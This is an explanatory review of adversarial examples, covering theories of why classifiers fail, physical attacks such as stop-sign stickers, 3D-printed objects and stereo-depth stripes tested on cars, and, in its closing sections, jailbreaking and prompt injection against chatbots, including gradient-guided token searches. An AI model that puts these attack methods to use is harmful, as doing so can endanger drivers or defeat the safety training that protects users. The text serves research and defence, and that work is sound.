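In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the data is part of the cause. Photographs contain patterns that predict the category well but that a small change can reverse. Training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier uses these patterns along with visible features such as ears and tails. An attacker can then reverse the patterns without altering anything a person would look at.

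"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker changes every image to make y · f(x) as low as the budget allows. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is called non-robust.

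An invented example shows why training favours such features. Suppose feature A averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, while feature B averages 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If both are normally distributed, A alone identifies about 84% of animals correctly and B alone about 99%. If they also vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each feature by its average for cats divided by its variance, which gives 1 for A and 125 for B. An average cat then scores 7.25. Lowering B by 0.1 reduces the score to −5.25, which is negative, so the classifier labels the cat a dog.

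To find out whether real photographs contain features like B, Ilyas and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on a set of photographs.
2. For each training image, they chose a target label and used projected gradient descent to compute a small perturbation that made the classifier give that label.
3. They relabelled the altered image with the target, so that a picture that still looked like a dog might now carry the label "frog".
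4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on the altered images and their new labels.
5. They tested the new classifier on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

They drew the targets at random in one version and used a fixed rule in the other, which assigned every dog, for example, the target "frog". The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test photographs from CIFAR-10 and from a restricted version of ImageNet.

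| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-target result is stronger evidence, because a classifier that relied on what people see would have learned to call dogs frogs and scored close to zero. The trained classifier learned from the faint patterns that the attack had added to the "frog" pictures, and those patterns also helped it recognise real frogs. So the patterns are predictive features of ordinary photographs, even though people don't notice or use them.

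Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. They took a network that had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples with their correct labels) and rebuilt each photograph to preserve mainly what that network responded to. A new network trained on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way had some robustness, which suggests that the training method is not the only cause of the weakness. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Their new network classified 42.2% of images correctly under changes of up to 3 grey levels, but only 2.0% under changes of up to 8, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. They found that the new network had still learned non-robust features from the rebuilt images.

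### Replies and later tests

The online journal Distill published several replies in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also carried faint traces of robust features, the kind people use. A simple classifier restricted to robust features reached 23.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on the random-target set, so these traces explain part of that result. After training on the fixed-target set, it reached only 6.8%, which is below chance. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the fixed-target result.

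*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrongly labeled images even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, kept only the 18,768 training images that it misclassified, and labeled them with its wrong predictions. A new network trained on these images alone reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace concluded that the labels leak information about the first network, and that the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is a case of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another.

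In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues answered that imitation would help on new photographs only if the first network's features were useful there, as they had originally claimed. They also cited Nakkiran's reply, which describes adversarial examples from which a new network learns almost nothing useful.

Nakkiran built these examples by searching for perturbations that fooled one network while ten others, trained on the same data, still answered correctly. The attack succeeded 98.6% of the time on the network it targeted. On a freshly trained network, it produced the chosen label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary projected gradient descent. In the fixed-target experiment, a classifier trained on the new examples got 2.5% of clean images right, compared with 23.7% for one trained on examples from the ordinary attack under the same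 budget. Nakkiran calls such examples "bugs", meaning faults of one network that reflect no useful pattern in the data.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted that bugs exist and said they had never meant to rule them out. They argued that repairing bugs would not be enough, because classifiers would still rely on non-robust features. Even untrained networks can have this weakness. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* reviews proofs that networks with random weights, which have learned no features from data, also have adversarial examples.

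Researchers also dispute the definition of a feature. In a second reply, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh showed that a feature could meet the definition by combining a robust, useful part with a fragile, useless one, and an attacker would flip only the useless part. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition allows such features, but argued that these couldn't explain their results, because a classifier trained on perturbations of the useless part would have failed on clean images.

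Later work measured how common the two kinds of adversarial example are. Crawford and colleagues attacked one network and measured how strongly the attack affected four others that differed only in their random starting weights. They took a perturbation to have changed a shared feature if the other four also reacted strongly, and counted it as a bug if those four barely reacted. With changes of at most 1 grey level, about 64% of the successful examples were bugs by their loosest threshold. The share fell to about 40% at 3 grey levels and 0.2% at 8, a common limit for CIFAR-10.

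Crawford and colleagues also found that sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that seeks flat regions of the loss, removed many of the bugs but left the features as easy to manipulate as before. The bugs and the features therefore appear to be separable weaknesses, although this depends on the assumption that networks trained on the same data learn the same features.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how meaningful non-robust features are. They trained networks on images reduced to either robust or non-robust features, using ordinary labelled training and three methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. With robust features from CIFAR-10, every method kept at least 79% of the accuracy it reached with full images. With non-robust features, the lowest share was 31%. Li and colleagues conclude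 that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. A classifier trained with labels can still rely on these shortcuts, however, and an attacker can exploit them.

### Storing more features than there is room for

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, develop an idea that Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022. Many researchers assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its internal values. A space of 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles. A network can store 100 features there if the directions overlap a little, an arrangement called superposition. To read feature j, the network measures how far its internal state extends along direction v_j, which gives

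reading of j = a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j),

where a_i is the strength of each feature and the sum runs over all the others. This sum is interference. It usually stays small, because few features are present in any one picture, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 80 features each have a strength of 0.05 and an overlap of 0.2 with feature j, they add 80 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.8 to its reading, although each adds only 0.01.

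Gorton and Lewis tested this on small artificial networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature occurred in the data. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, apart from one marked dip, and adversarial training reduced both.

The researchers could not control superposition in real networks, so they looked for signs of it using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent the first network's internal values with only a few active features at a time. The autoencoder reconstructed the internal values of ResNet-18 networks more accurately when those networks had been adversarially trained, which suggests that their features overlapped less. In the last stage of the network, images attacked with projected gradient descent activated 2.8 times as many features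 as clean images. Both findings fit the explanation, but neither shows that reducing superposition would make an ordinary classifier robust.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) predicted the attacks themselves. For small artificial networks, they calculated the best perturbation from the overlaps between classes. Projected gradient descent found perturbations in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction. When the network had one dimension per class, so that classes did not need to overlap, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

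They then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. When this layer had only two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the overlaps predicted well which other classes an attack would push up or down, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. This counts against superposition at the output layer as a general explanation, because ordinary classifiers with ample room there are fragile too. The ResNet-50 that Crawford and colleagues attacked has 2,048 dimensions for ten classes, and its accuracy fell to 0.7% under changes of up to 8 grey levels. Overlap in earlier layers may matter more, but it is harder to measure. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for the weakness but not necessary.

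### Do people share the weakness?

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, computed perturbations that fooled several networks at once and showed the altered pictures to people for less than a tenth of a second. When participants had to choose between two categories, such as snake and spider, the perturbations shifted their choices towards the attack's target category. As a control, the researchers added the same perturbations upside down. These did not have the same effect, so added noise alone does not explain the shift.

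In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of one photograph and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed something else. People chose the version the attack had pushed towards "cat" more often than they would have by chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 grey levels.

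People therefore respond slightly to some of the same patterns as networks, as we would expect if the patterns are properties of the images and not of a single network. But the perturbations only shift people's answers somewhat when they must choose between given options, whereas a network will confidently classify a perturbed image of a panda as a gibbon. The comparison is also uneven because nobody can compute gradients through a human brain. Both studies had to transfer perturbations from networks to people, so how people would respond to a white-box attack remains unknown.

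### What each explanation predicts

Another test of the explanations is how adversarial examples transfer between networks. If these examples exploit useful features of the data, the same examples should fool networks that learn the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on their fixed-target images. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images. Nakkiran's examples fit the same trend, since they don't transfer and networks trained on them learn nothing useful.

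If superposition explains the weakness, whether attacks transfer between two networks should depend on whether the networks arrange their features alike. In the artificial networks of Stevinson and colleagues, patterns in the data determined how similar the arrangements were. Transfer rose from 5% when features occurred independently to 98% when strong correlations led every network to nearly the same arrangement. In both accounts the data shape transfer, but the accounts differ on whether a feature is fragile in itself or because of how the network stores it. To find out which is right, researchers would have to change how a real classifier stores features without changing the data, and measure whether robustness improves.

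| Explanation | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | One gradient step is enough to fool a network | Often true for any wrong label, but rarely for a chosen label on Inception-v3 |
| Concentration of measure | Any classifier leaves most data points near a different label | Proved for spread-out data, but real photographs are highly concentrated |
| Oversized sets of accepted images | More robust networks accept images that vary in fewer directions | Held across 18 networks, though only as a correlation |
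| Non-robust features | Adversarial images with their target labels teach a network to classify clean images | Held in the original experiment and in repetitions, but not for Nakkiran's "bugs" |
| Superposition | Less overlap between features means more robustness | Held broadly in small artificial networks, with only indirect evidence from real classifiers |

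## How do classifiers fail on altered objects and on inputs no one has tampered with?

An attacker who wants to fool a classifier through a camera has to alter an object or print a picture, since they usually can't edit the file the classifier receives. The camera then records the object or picture at whatever angle, distance and brightness the scene has. Each step damages the perturbation, because printers can't reproduce all colours, camera sensors add noise, and from far away several printed dots merge into one pixel.

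In the linear classifier with 150,528 inputs, a change of one grey level per value raised the score by 5.9 only because every change had the same sign as its weight. If printing and photographing the picture reverses a quarter of the signs, those changes cancel another quarter, and the score rises by only half as much, about 2.95. A logit that started at −3 then stays just below zero, and the attack fails. If half the signs are wrong, the perturbation has no more effect than random noise. Shifting the picture by a few pixels can have this effect, because each change then falls on a value whose weight may have the opposite sign.

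Some perturbations still work after being printed and photographed. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and cropped the pictures out. They limited the changes to 16 grey levels and did not design them to withstand the camera. Even so, a large fraction of the pictures fooled Inception-v3. But they held the phone roughly straight above the page in normal indoor light. Software then used markers in the corners to warp each picture back into a square, which returned the perturbation to nearly its original position.

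According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that such attacks were hard to carry out under realistic changes of view, and two other groups soon responded with attacks designed to work despite those changes. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) identifies printing as the main obstacle. Its attack computes the loss from the model's output on a photograph of the printed image, not on the digital file. With pixel changes limited to between 2 and 16 grey levels, the attack often reduced accuracy on the photographs to zero, although the same images worked poorly as attacks in digital form.

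### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put the changes of view into the attack itself. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for one image that works on average over many random transformations t, such as rotations, changes of scale and changes of brightness. For an original image x, the attacker chooses the altered image x′ to maximise

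E[log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))],

where E is the average over the transformations, d measures how different the two images look after the same transformation, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts. At each step the attacker draws a fresh sample of transformations, computes the gradient through each one, and averages the results. A change that helps from one angle and hurts from another largely cancels out, while a change that helps from most angles remains.

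Athalye and colleagues varied the scale of flat images from 0.9 to 1.4, rotated them by up to 22.5 degrees either way, shifted them, lightened or darkened them, and added noise. They altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a random target label, and tested each one under 1,000 new transformations. Inception-v3 gave the target label 96.4% of the time and the correct label 0.9% of the time.

The same method works for solid objects if the transformation includes rendering the object as an image. The attacker alters the object's surface pattern. For a fixed pose, each pixel of the image is a weighted sum of the colors of points on the surface, plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues made patterns for ten 3D models, with 20 target labels each. The success rate averaged 83.4% but varied widely between objects and targets.

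They then 3D-printed two of the objects in colour and photographed each from 100 different viewpoints. To allow for inaccurate printing, they had included random colour errors of up to 30% in the transformations. Inception-v3 classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, as something else wrong in 16 and correctly in two. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59, as something else wrong in 31 and correctly in ten. It had classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. The other wrong labels were often similar to the target label, and "revolver" and "holster" were common for the turtle.

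An adversarial example needs a larger perturbation to work across a wider range of views, and some of the altered objects looked noticeably different from the originals. The attack is also not guaranteed to work from views outside the range that the attacker sampled.

### Spectacles, patches and stickers

Sharif and colleagues had already fooled a face-recognition system in 2016 with printed eyeglass frames. According to Athalye and colleagues, the attacker collected a set of portraits and searched for one pattern that lowered the loss for the chosen identity across all of them. The pattern could cover only the frames, but could change those pixels by any amount. A colour map kept the pattern to colours the printer could reproduce. The portraits showed faces from the front, with little variation in distance or lighting, so the result is weak evidence of how the attack would work against a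 camera that sees people from all sides.

*Adversarial Patch* (2017) dropped the requirement that the change be hard to notice. Brown and colleagues used expectation over transformation to compute a conspicuous sticker that makes a classifier give a chosen label to any scene that contains it. Because the sticker has to work in any scene, the attacker can print it without knowing what else the camera will see. They computed it on several classifiers at once, with access to the classifiers' weights. The sticker also had some effect on a phone app it was not designed to fool, but it had to be larger there, and it worked best within 20 degrees of upright.

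*Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior* (2019) compared computed patches with ordinary pictures of the target category pasted into the scene, to test whether patches work simply because they look like the target object. The computed patches caused more errors, so they must contain something that affects the classifier more than a picture of the real object does.

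In the best-known demonstration, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues designed stickers for a stop sign that would look like graffiti to a passer-by. To find where the classifier was most sensitive, they first computed a perturbation over the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated it in a few places. They then confined the stickers to those places and recomputed the pattern, averaging over both synthetic changes and real photographs of signs from different distances and angles. They included the photographs because they doubted that simulation alone would capture all physical effects.

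Eykholt and colleagues also penalised colours that a printer can't produce. For each colour in the sticker, they multiplied its distances from all the printable colours. The product is zero if the colour exactly matches a printable one, and grows as the colour moves away from all of them.

Eykholt's group put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and their classifier gave the target label, "Speed Limit 45", in every photograph taken at fixed positions and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. On another classifier, trained on German signs, stickers succeeded in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the frames. The group had built both classifiers and knew their weights. The classifiers received pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas the software in a car has to find the sign in the scene first. According to *Adversarial camera stickers*, Lu and colleagues found that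 these stickers did not fool the detectors of the time, which both locate and classify signs. Eykholt's group later extended the method to a detector.

### Attacks on production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) rebuilt three published academic attacks and tried them on four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Their study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025. The attacks were meant to stop the car from detecting a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign. They were the detector version of Eykholt's method, RP2, and two others, SIB and FTE. The researchers computed each attack on two surrogate detectors, printed the results and drove past each sign three times on an empty rooftop car park.

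Two of the 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign worked in all three runs, and the other 28 failed every time. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car, which still recognised the speed-limit sign under every attack. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. The FTE attack had fooled a commercial car in its inventors' test, but it failed on all four cars here.

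Some of the gap arises because the laboratory stickers were computed on the model they were tested on, while these attacks had to transfer to unknown software. But the 51.6% figure is also for transfer. Poor copying of the attacks is also an unlikely cause, since the rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals, or better, on the models they were computed on.

Wang and colleagues found another likely reason in how cars store detections. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove on. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location. An attack that makes such a car detect a nonexistent sign has to succeed only once, but one that hides a real sign has to succeed throughout the approach.

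Suppose the approach consists of m stretches, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign, and the attack succeeds in each stretch with probability f. Then

hiding succeeds with probability f^m,

a false sign appears with probability 1 − (1 − f)^m.

With five stretches, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time in each stretch succeeds overall 59% of the time, while an attack that creates a false sign 20% of the time in each succeeds overall 67% of the time. The table applies this calculation, with a separate f for each distance, to printed stop signs that Wang and colleagues tested outdoors on academic detectors.

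| Hiding attack | Known model, average per frame | Known model, whole approach | Transfer, average per frame | Transfer, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2's success rate falls so far on the known model because the attack almost always hid the sign beyond 20 metres but hid it in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, a gap that an average over all distances conceals. Attacks that create false signs, however, benefit from the memory. By the same calculation, SIB's false-sign attack had a success rate of 87.6% over the whole approach on the known academic detector and 64.2% in transfer to others. Wang and colleagues did not test such attacks on the cars, so how well production cars resist them is unknown.

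But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car that did not remember signs resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign detection, and the car that twice missed the stop sign was one of those that did remember. The formula also treats the stretches as independent, but successive views of one sign resemble each other, so an attack that works in one stretch will often work in the next. The true rates for hiding may therefore be higher than those in the table. The low test speed also made the sign harder to hide. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, compared with less than four at 30 mph, so the tested cars had far more time to detect the sign at least once.

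The study also did not test attacks that make a classifier misread one sign as another, as the original stickers did. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that speed-limit signs altered in this way consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. Production cars can therefore be vulnerable, but an attack's success on one car is poor evidence that it will work on another. A later section covers driving systems built on vision-language models.

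### Stripes that change the apparent distance

Some physical attacks exploit the way a system measures the scene, without any computed perturbation. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions and looks for matching points. The nearer a point is, the further it shifts between the pictures. The distance is

distance = focal length × gap between the lenses / shift.

In a stereo camera with a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 0.12 metres apart, a car 7 metres away shifts by 12 pixels between the two images. If the back of the car has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, a shift of 8 or 16 pixels lines the stripes up just as well, so the software may place the car at 10.5 or 5.25 metres instead.

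In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used simple repeating patterns to control this error. They tested the attack on two widely used matching algorithms, three neural networks, a system that combines stereo with laser measurements, and two commercial cameras. On one of the cameras, the ZED2, the attack could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, half a second of the pattern made a popular autonomous-driving program brake hard, and in simulation the attack worked at up to 40 km/h.

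The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car made part of the car seem closer than it was, and that a small pattern in the right place can be enough. Earlier work suggests that the choice of pattern matters a great deal. In *DepthVanish* (2025), when a small patch carried a plainly repeated pattern, the estimated distance was still 7.1 metres against a true distance of 7, and the attack needed a more structured design. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) searched through patterns instead of adjusting pixels one by one, and the resulting patches were more effective and transferred better than optimised ones.

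Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective. They propose comparing how well each candidate match fits and suppressing the depth error when several fit about equally well. This would also help without an attacker, since regularly spaced objects such as fence slats can cause the same error. It would not cover every fault in a stereo system. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a scratch on one of the two lenses made a commercial stereo camera report a surface 21 metres away as being about 2 metres away.

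### Errors without an attacker

A fence that confuses a stereo camera is one of many failures on inputs that nobody has altered. Classifiers also fail on objects in unusual poses. Before adding any adversarial pattern, Athalye and colleagues rendered their ten 3D models from random angles, and Inception-v3 recognised only 68.8% of the images. Alcorn and colleagues searched more widely in 2018 and reported that a network misread 97% of the possible poses of objects that it recognised easily in their usual positions. For instance, it might classify a school bus on its side as a snowplough. Photographs on the web mostly show buses upright, so a classifier trained on them learns little about what an overturned one looks like. The share of poses misread depends heavily on which objects and poses a test includes.

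Classifiers also fail on ordinary photographs. In 2019 Hendrycks and colleagues released ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 natural photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 classifier got them wrong. Another network, DenseNet-121, recognised only about 2% of them. The low score is partly a result of the selection, but it also shows that different networks make the same mistakes. Many of the pictures show a familiar object against an unexpected background, or one that usually goes with something else.

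Later models have surpassed that score. CLIP reached 77% in 2021 without training on ImageNet's labels, and CoCa, a larger model of the same general kind, reached 90% in 2022. Yet Salvatore and colleagues found that CLIP still classified an enormous variety of altered noise as pictures of a bedroom. Broader training data had helped it recognise rare scenes but had not removed its sensitivity to computed changes.

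Misleading scenes still cause errors in systems that estimate depth. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) tested twelve trained networks on 404 photographs, some of which show a screen displaying a video frame. A network can wrongly predict the depth of the displayed scene instead of the flat screen. The networks made this kind of error in 33.4% of all network-photograph pairs. A second camera 63 millimetres away distinguished the competing interpretations in only a minority of the pictures, and the paper's proposed system gives no answer for the rest.

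Classifiers can also be confident about images in which people see no object. In 2014 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced unrecognisable patterns that networks labelled as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. Kurakin and colleagues mention a less systematic test in which such images still fooled networks after being photographed. One reason is that a standard classifier has to divide its probability among a fixed list of labels, with no option for "none of these". The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. With two labels, logits of 15 and 5 give the first a probability of 99.995%, and so do logits of −5 and −15, even if the negative values mean that neither label fits well. High confidence therefore means that one label scored well above the others, which doesn't establish that the object is there.

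### How an attacker can use ordinary errors

Natural errors, such as those caused by an unusual pose or background, turn up through ordinary sampling, and a person can usually see what is odd about the image. In an optimised attack, the attacker has to compute a small harmful perturbation, but can start from almost any picture and often choose which label the classifier gives. Someone who relies on natural errors has less control because they are limited to mistakes the classifier already makes.

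A seller who wants to get a banned product past an image filter needs only one photograph that the filter misreads, and can try different angles, backgrounds and lighting until an upload succeeds. This doesn't require access to the filter's weights or gradients. If several networks misread the same images, the seller can also experiment on a freely available model first. The phishing pages described earlier, with their cropped and blurred images, seem to have evaded their detector through this kind of trial and error. An attacker can also automate the search. Nguyen and colleagues made some of their meaningless images with an evolutionary algorithm, which changes pictures at random and keeps those that raise the classifier's confidence.

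A limit on perturbation size gives no protection here, because the attacker may photograph a different scene. Detecting computed noise doesn't help either, since the picture contains none. Both defenses also fail against misleading words placed in a scene, which a later section covers along with images that change when software resizes them.

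## Why are these attacks rarer against text-only generative models?

People attack text-only language models all the time, but mostly with readable sentences and seldom with the small computed changes that mislead image classifiers. Some of the causes are technical. Text can't change by a tiny amount as pixels can, readers tend to notice a changed word, and a chatbot's answer has no single correct label that an attacker can try to make it miss. Writing an instruction is also often easier than computing such a change. The rest of the difference is in naming, because security guides have filed crafted prompts under other headings.

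### Text changes only in whole tokens

An attacker can raise a pixel's value from 100 to 101 without visibly changing the picture. There is no such small step between two tokens. A spammer can replace "prize" with "award", but can't send a word a hundredth of the way from one to the other.

This takes away much of the value of gradients. Inside the model each token becomes an embedding, and the loss changes smoothly as the numbers in the embedding change, so a white-box attacker can still compute a gradient. If e is the embedding of the present token and e′ that of a possible replacement, the gradient predicts

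L(e′) ≈ L(e) + (e′ − e) · ∇L(e).

The fast gradient sign method relies on the same straight-line approximation. The approximation is good for images because the attacker can keep the step short. A text attack has to move the full distance from one token to another, and the loss may curve a great deal over that distance.

Suppose that an embedding is a single number, that the only tokens lie at 0, 1 and 3, and that the loss the attacker wants to reduce is lowest at 0.4. Gradient descent from 0 moves to 0.4, where there is no token. Rounding to the nearest token takes the attacker back to 0, so the loss is unchanged.

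Attackers therefore use the gradient mainly to choose which token replacements to test. In the token search that *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes, the gradient supplies a list of promising replacements, and the attacker runs the model to find out which of them lower the loss. Testing every possibility is infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 1.5 million ways to change one token in a string of 30, and about 10¹⁴¹ different strings of that length. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) still calls the discreteness of tokens the core obstacle to attacks on text, and adds that meaningful solutions are sparse.

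Discrete tokens make these attacks harder only if the attacker's own input is limited to them. Some models convert a picture into a short sequence of tokens from a fixed list before processing it, but this rounding doesn't necessarily absorb a small perturbation. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) tested models that represent a picture by 128 such tokens, and found that perturbing the pixels changed about 125 of them on average, even when the attack failed. The attacker could still adjust the pixels, so the search could still proceed in small steps.

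### A changed word is visible and may change the meaning

An image attacker can limit changes to 8 grey levels per pixel and be fairly sure that a panda will still look like a panda. No comparable rule exists for text. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* that inserting the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so even a strict limit on the number of edits doesn't ensure that the meaning is preserved. If "I would recommend this film" becomes "I would not recommend this film" and a classifier changes its label from positive to negative, the classifier is right, and the edited sentence is not an adversarial example because the correct label has changed too.

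Attackers have tried to stay within that limit by substituting synonyms, choosing words with similar embeddings, or using a second language model to propose words that fit the context. The altered text often contains misspellings, bad grammar or odd word choices that a careful reader will notice.

Text classifiers are nevertheless fragile, and they are the main exception to the rarity of these attacks on text. Guo and colleagues report that BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification, correctly classified 94.2% of the articles in AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic (their table of results gives 95.1%). An older attack called BERT-Attack, which replaces words with alternatives that a language model proposes, reduced this to 10.6%, and their own attack reduced it to 2.5%. Text classifiers still did slightly better than image models, as the researchers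 note that attacks can reduce the accuracy of image models to zero on almost all tasks.

The GBDA attack avoids the gaps between tokens during its search by blending them. For each position, the attacker keeps a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary instead of one token, and gives the model the weighted average of the corresponding embeddings. A position might be 70% "good" and 30% "fine", and gradient descent can shift those shares smoothly. Two penalties discourage text that is not fluent or that drifts from the original meaning. After the search, the attacker draws real tokens according to the probabilities until a sample misleads the classifier. Some samples fail because the search optimised blends rather than the real tokens the classifier now receives.

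The attack reduced accuracy to below 10% for almost every combination of three models and several tasks, including classifying film and business reviews as positive or negative. In most cases, the altered texts scored about 0.8 or higher out of 1 on an automatic measure of how close their meaning was to the originals. This measure only roughly approximates human judgement, so some of the successes may be texts whose correct label had changed.

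Look-alike characters are the closest thing in text to an invisible perturbation. The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter "а" are indistinguishable in most fonts but have different codes. A word with the wrong one looks normal to a reader and keeps its meaning, but the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, breaks it into different and often rarer tokens. The change is still discrete, and it is much easier to undo than a perturbation of pixels, since software can convert look-alikes to one standard alphabet before the model receives the text.

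### An open-ended answer has no single correct label

An attack on an image classifier succeeds when it changes the label. Chatbots have no such simple test, because the same answer can be worded in different ways. A chatbot asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris" or "The capital is Paris", and both are right. Many chatbots also pick their tokens partly at random, so their wording varies between runs even without an attack. An untargeted attack, which aims only to change the output, is therefore not a very meaningful goal. The attacker first has to decide what counts as a failure and then find a way to measure it.

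*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the discreteness of tokens as a fundamental obstacle to these attacks and the generation of long answers as a practical one. To judge a long answer, an attacker has to let the model write it one token at a time, and a gradient through all of those steps takes a great deal of computation. The attacker can avoid this by choosing a short string in advance and measuring how probable the model makes it. The task then becomes an ordinary targeted attack on a classifier whose labels are tokens.

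The shortcut makes the results harder to interpret. Carlini and colleagues counted an attack as successful if an offensive word appeared anywhere in the answer, even in the few cases where the chatbot immediately retracted it. Robust accuracy, the usual measure for image classifiers, also has no exact counterpart for open-ended answers. Researchers instead report an attack's success rate, which depends on who or what judged the answers.

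### Plain instructions often serve the attacker better

Image classifiers don't take requests, so an attacker who wants a traffic-sign classifier to output "speed limit" has to exploit the way it processes pixels. Chatbots are built to act on what people write, so an attacker can also try wording a request in a way that gets the desired output. Carlini and colleagues recall that early attacks on ChatGPT worked by social engineering, such as presenting a forbidden request as research. These attacks require neither gradients nor access to the weights, so anyone who can write to the chatbot can attempt them.

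The OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* estimates that an evasion attack on an unknown model takes thousands of queries, while prompt injection may take dozens to hundreds of crafted inputs, and attackers can often reuse ones that already work elsewhere. The AI Exchange is a guide to AI security that more than 170 contributors maintain under OWASP, best known for its guidance on web software security. These estimates are rules of thumb for planning defences, but the one for evasion fits the measurements of Ilyas and colleagues, whose black-box attacks on an image classifier typically took more than 10,000 queries even in the easiest setting.

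Attackers of text-only models also have less need to hide their changes. Someone trying to make a chatbot break its developer's rules is usually the only person who reads the conversation, so they gain nothing by keeping a change small. A third party who plants text in a document or an email for someone else's assistant to process does have a reason to hide it, but can still choose the wording freely, whereas someone who alters a photograph has to preserve what it shows.

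### When a weak search looked like robustness

In 2023 it was still unclear whether strings found by an algorithm could defeat a chatbot's training to refuse harmful requests. Carlini and colleagues tested this with GBDA and ARCA, the two strongest text attacks they knew of. They took harmless conversations and let the attacker add up to 30 tokens of any kind before or after the user's question. The attacker tried to make the model produce a chosen piece of offensive text, one to three tokens long. The attacker could not alter the markers that chat software places after the user's message, so a few fixed tokens always separated the attack from the answer.

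They tried this on three open models. GPT-2 was an older model with no training as a chatbot, LLaMA had no safety training, and Vicuna was a version of LLaMA trained to avoid harmful output.

| Model | ARCA, before the question | GBDA, before the question | ARCA, after the question | GBDA, after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 12% | 84% | 16% |
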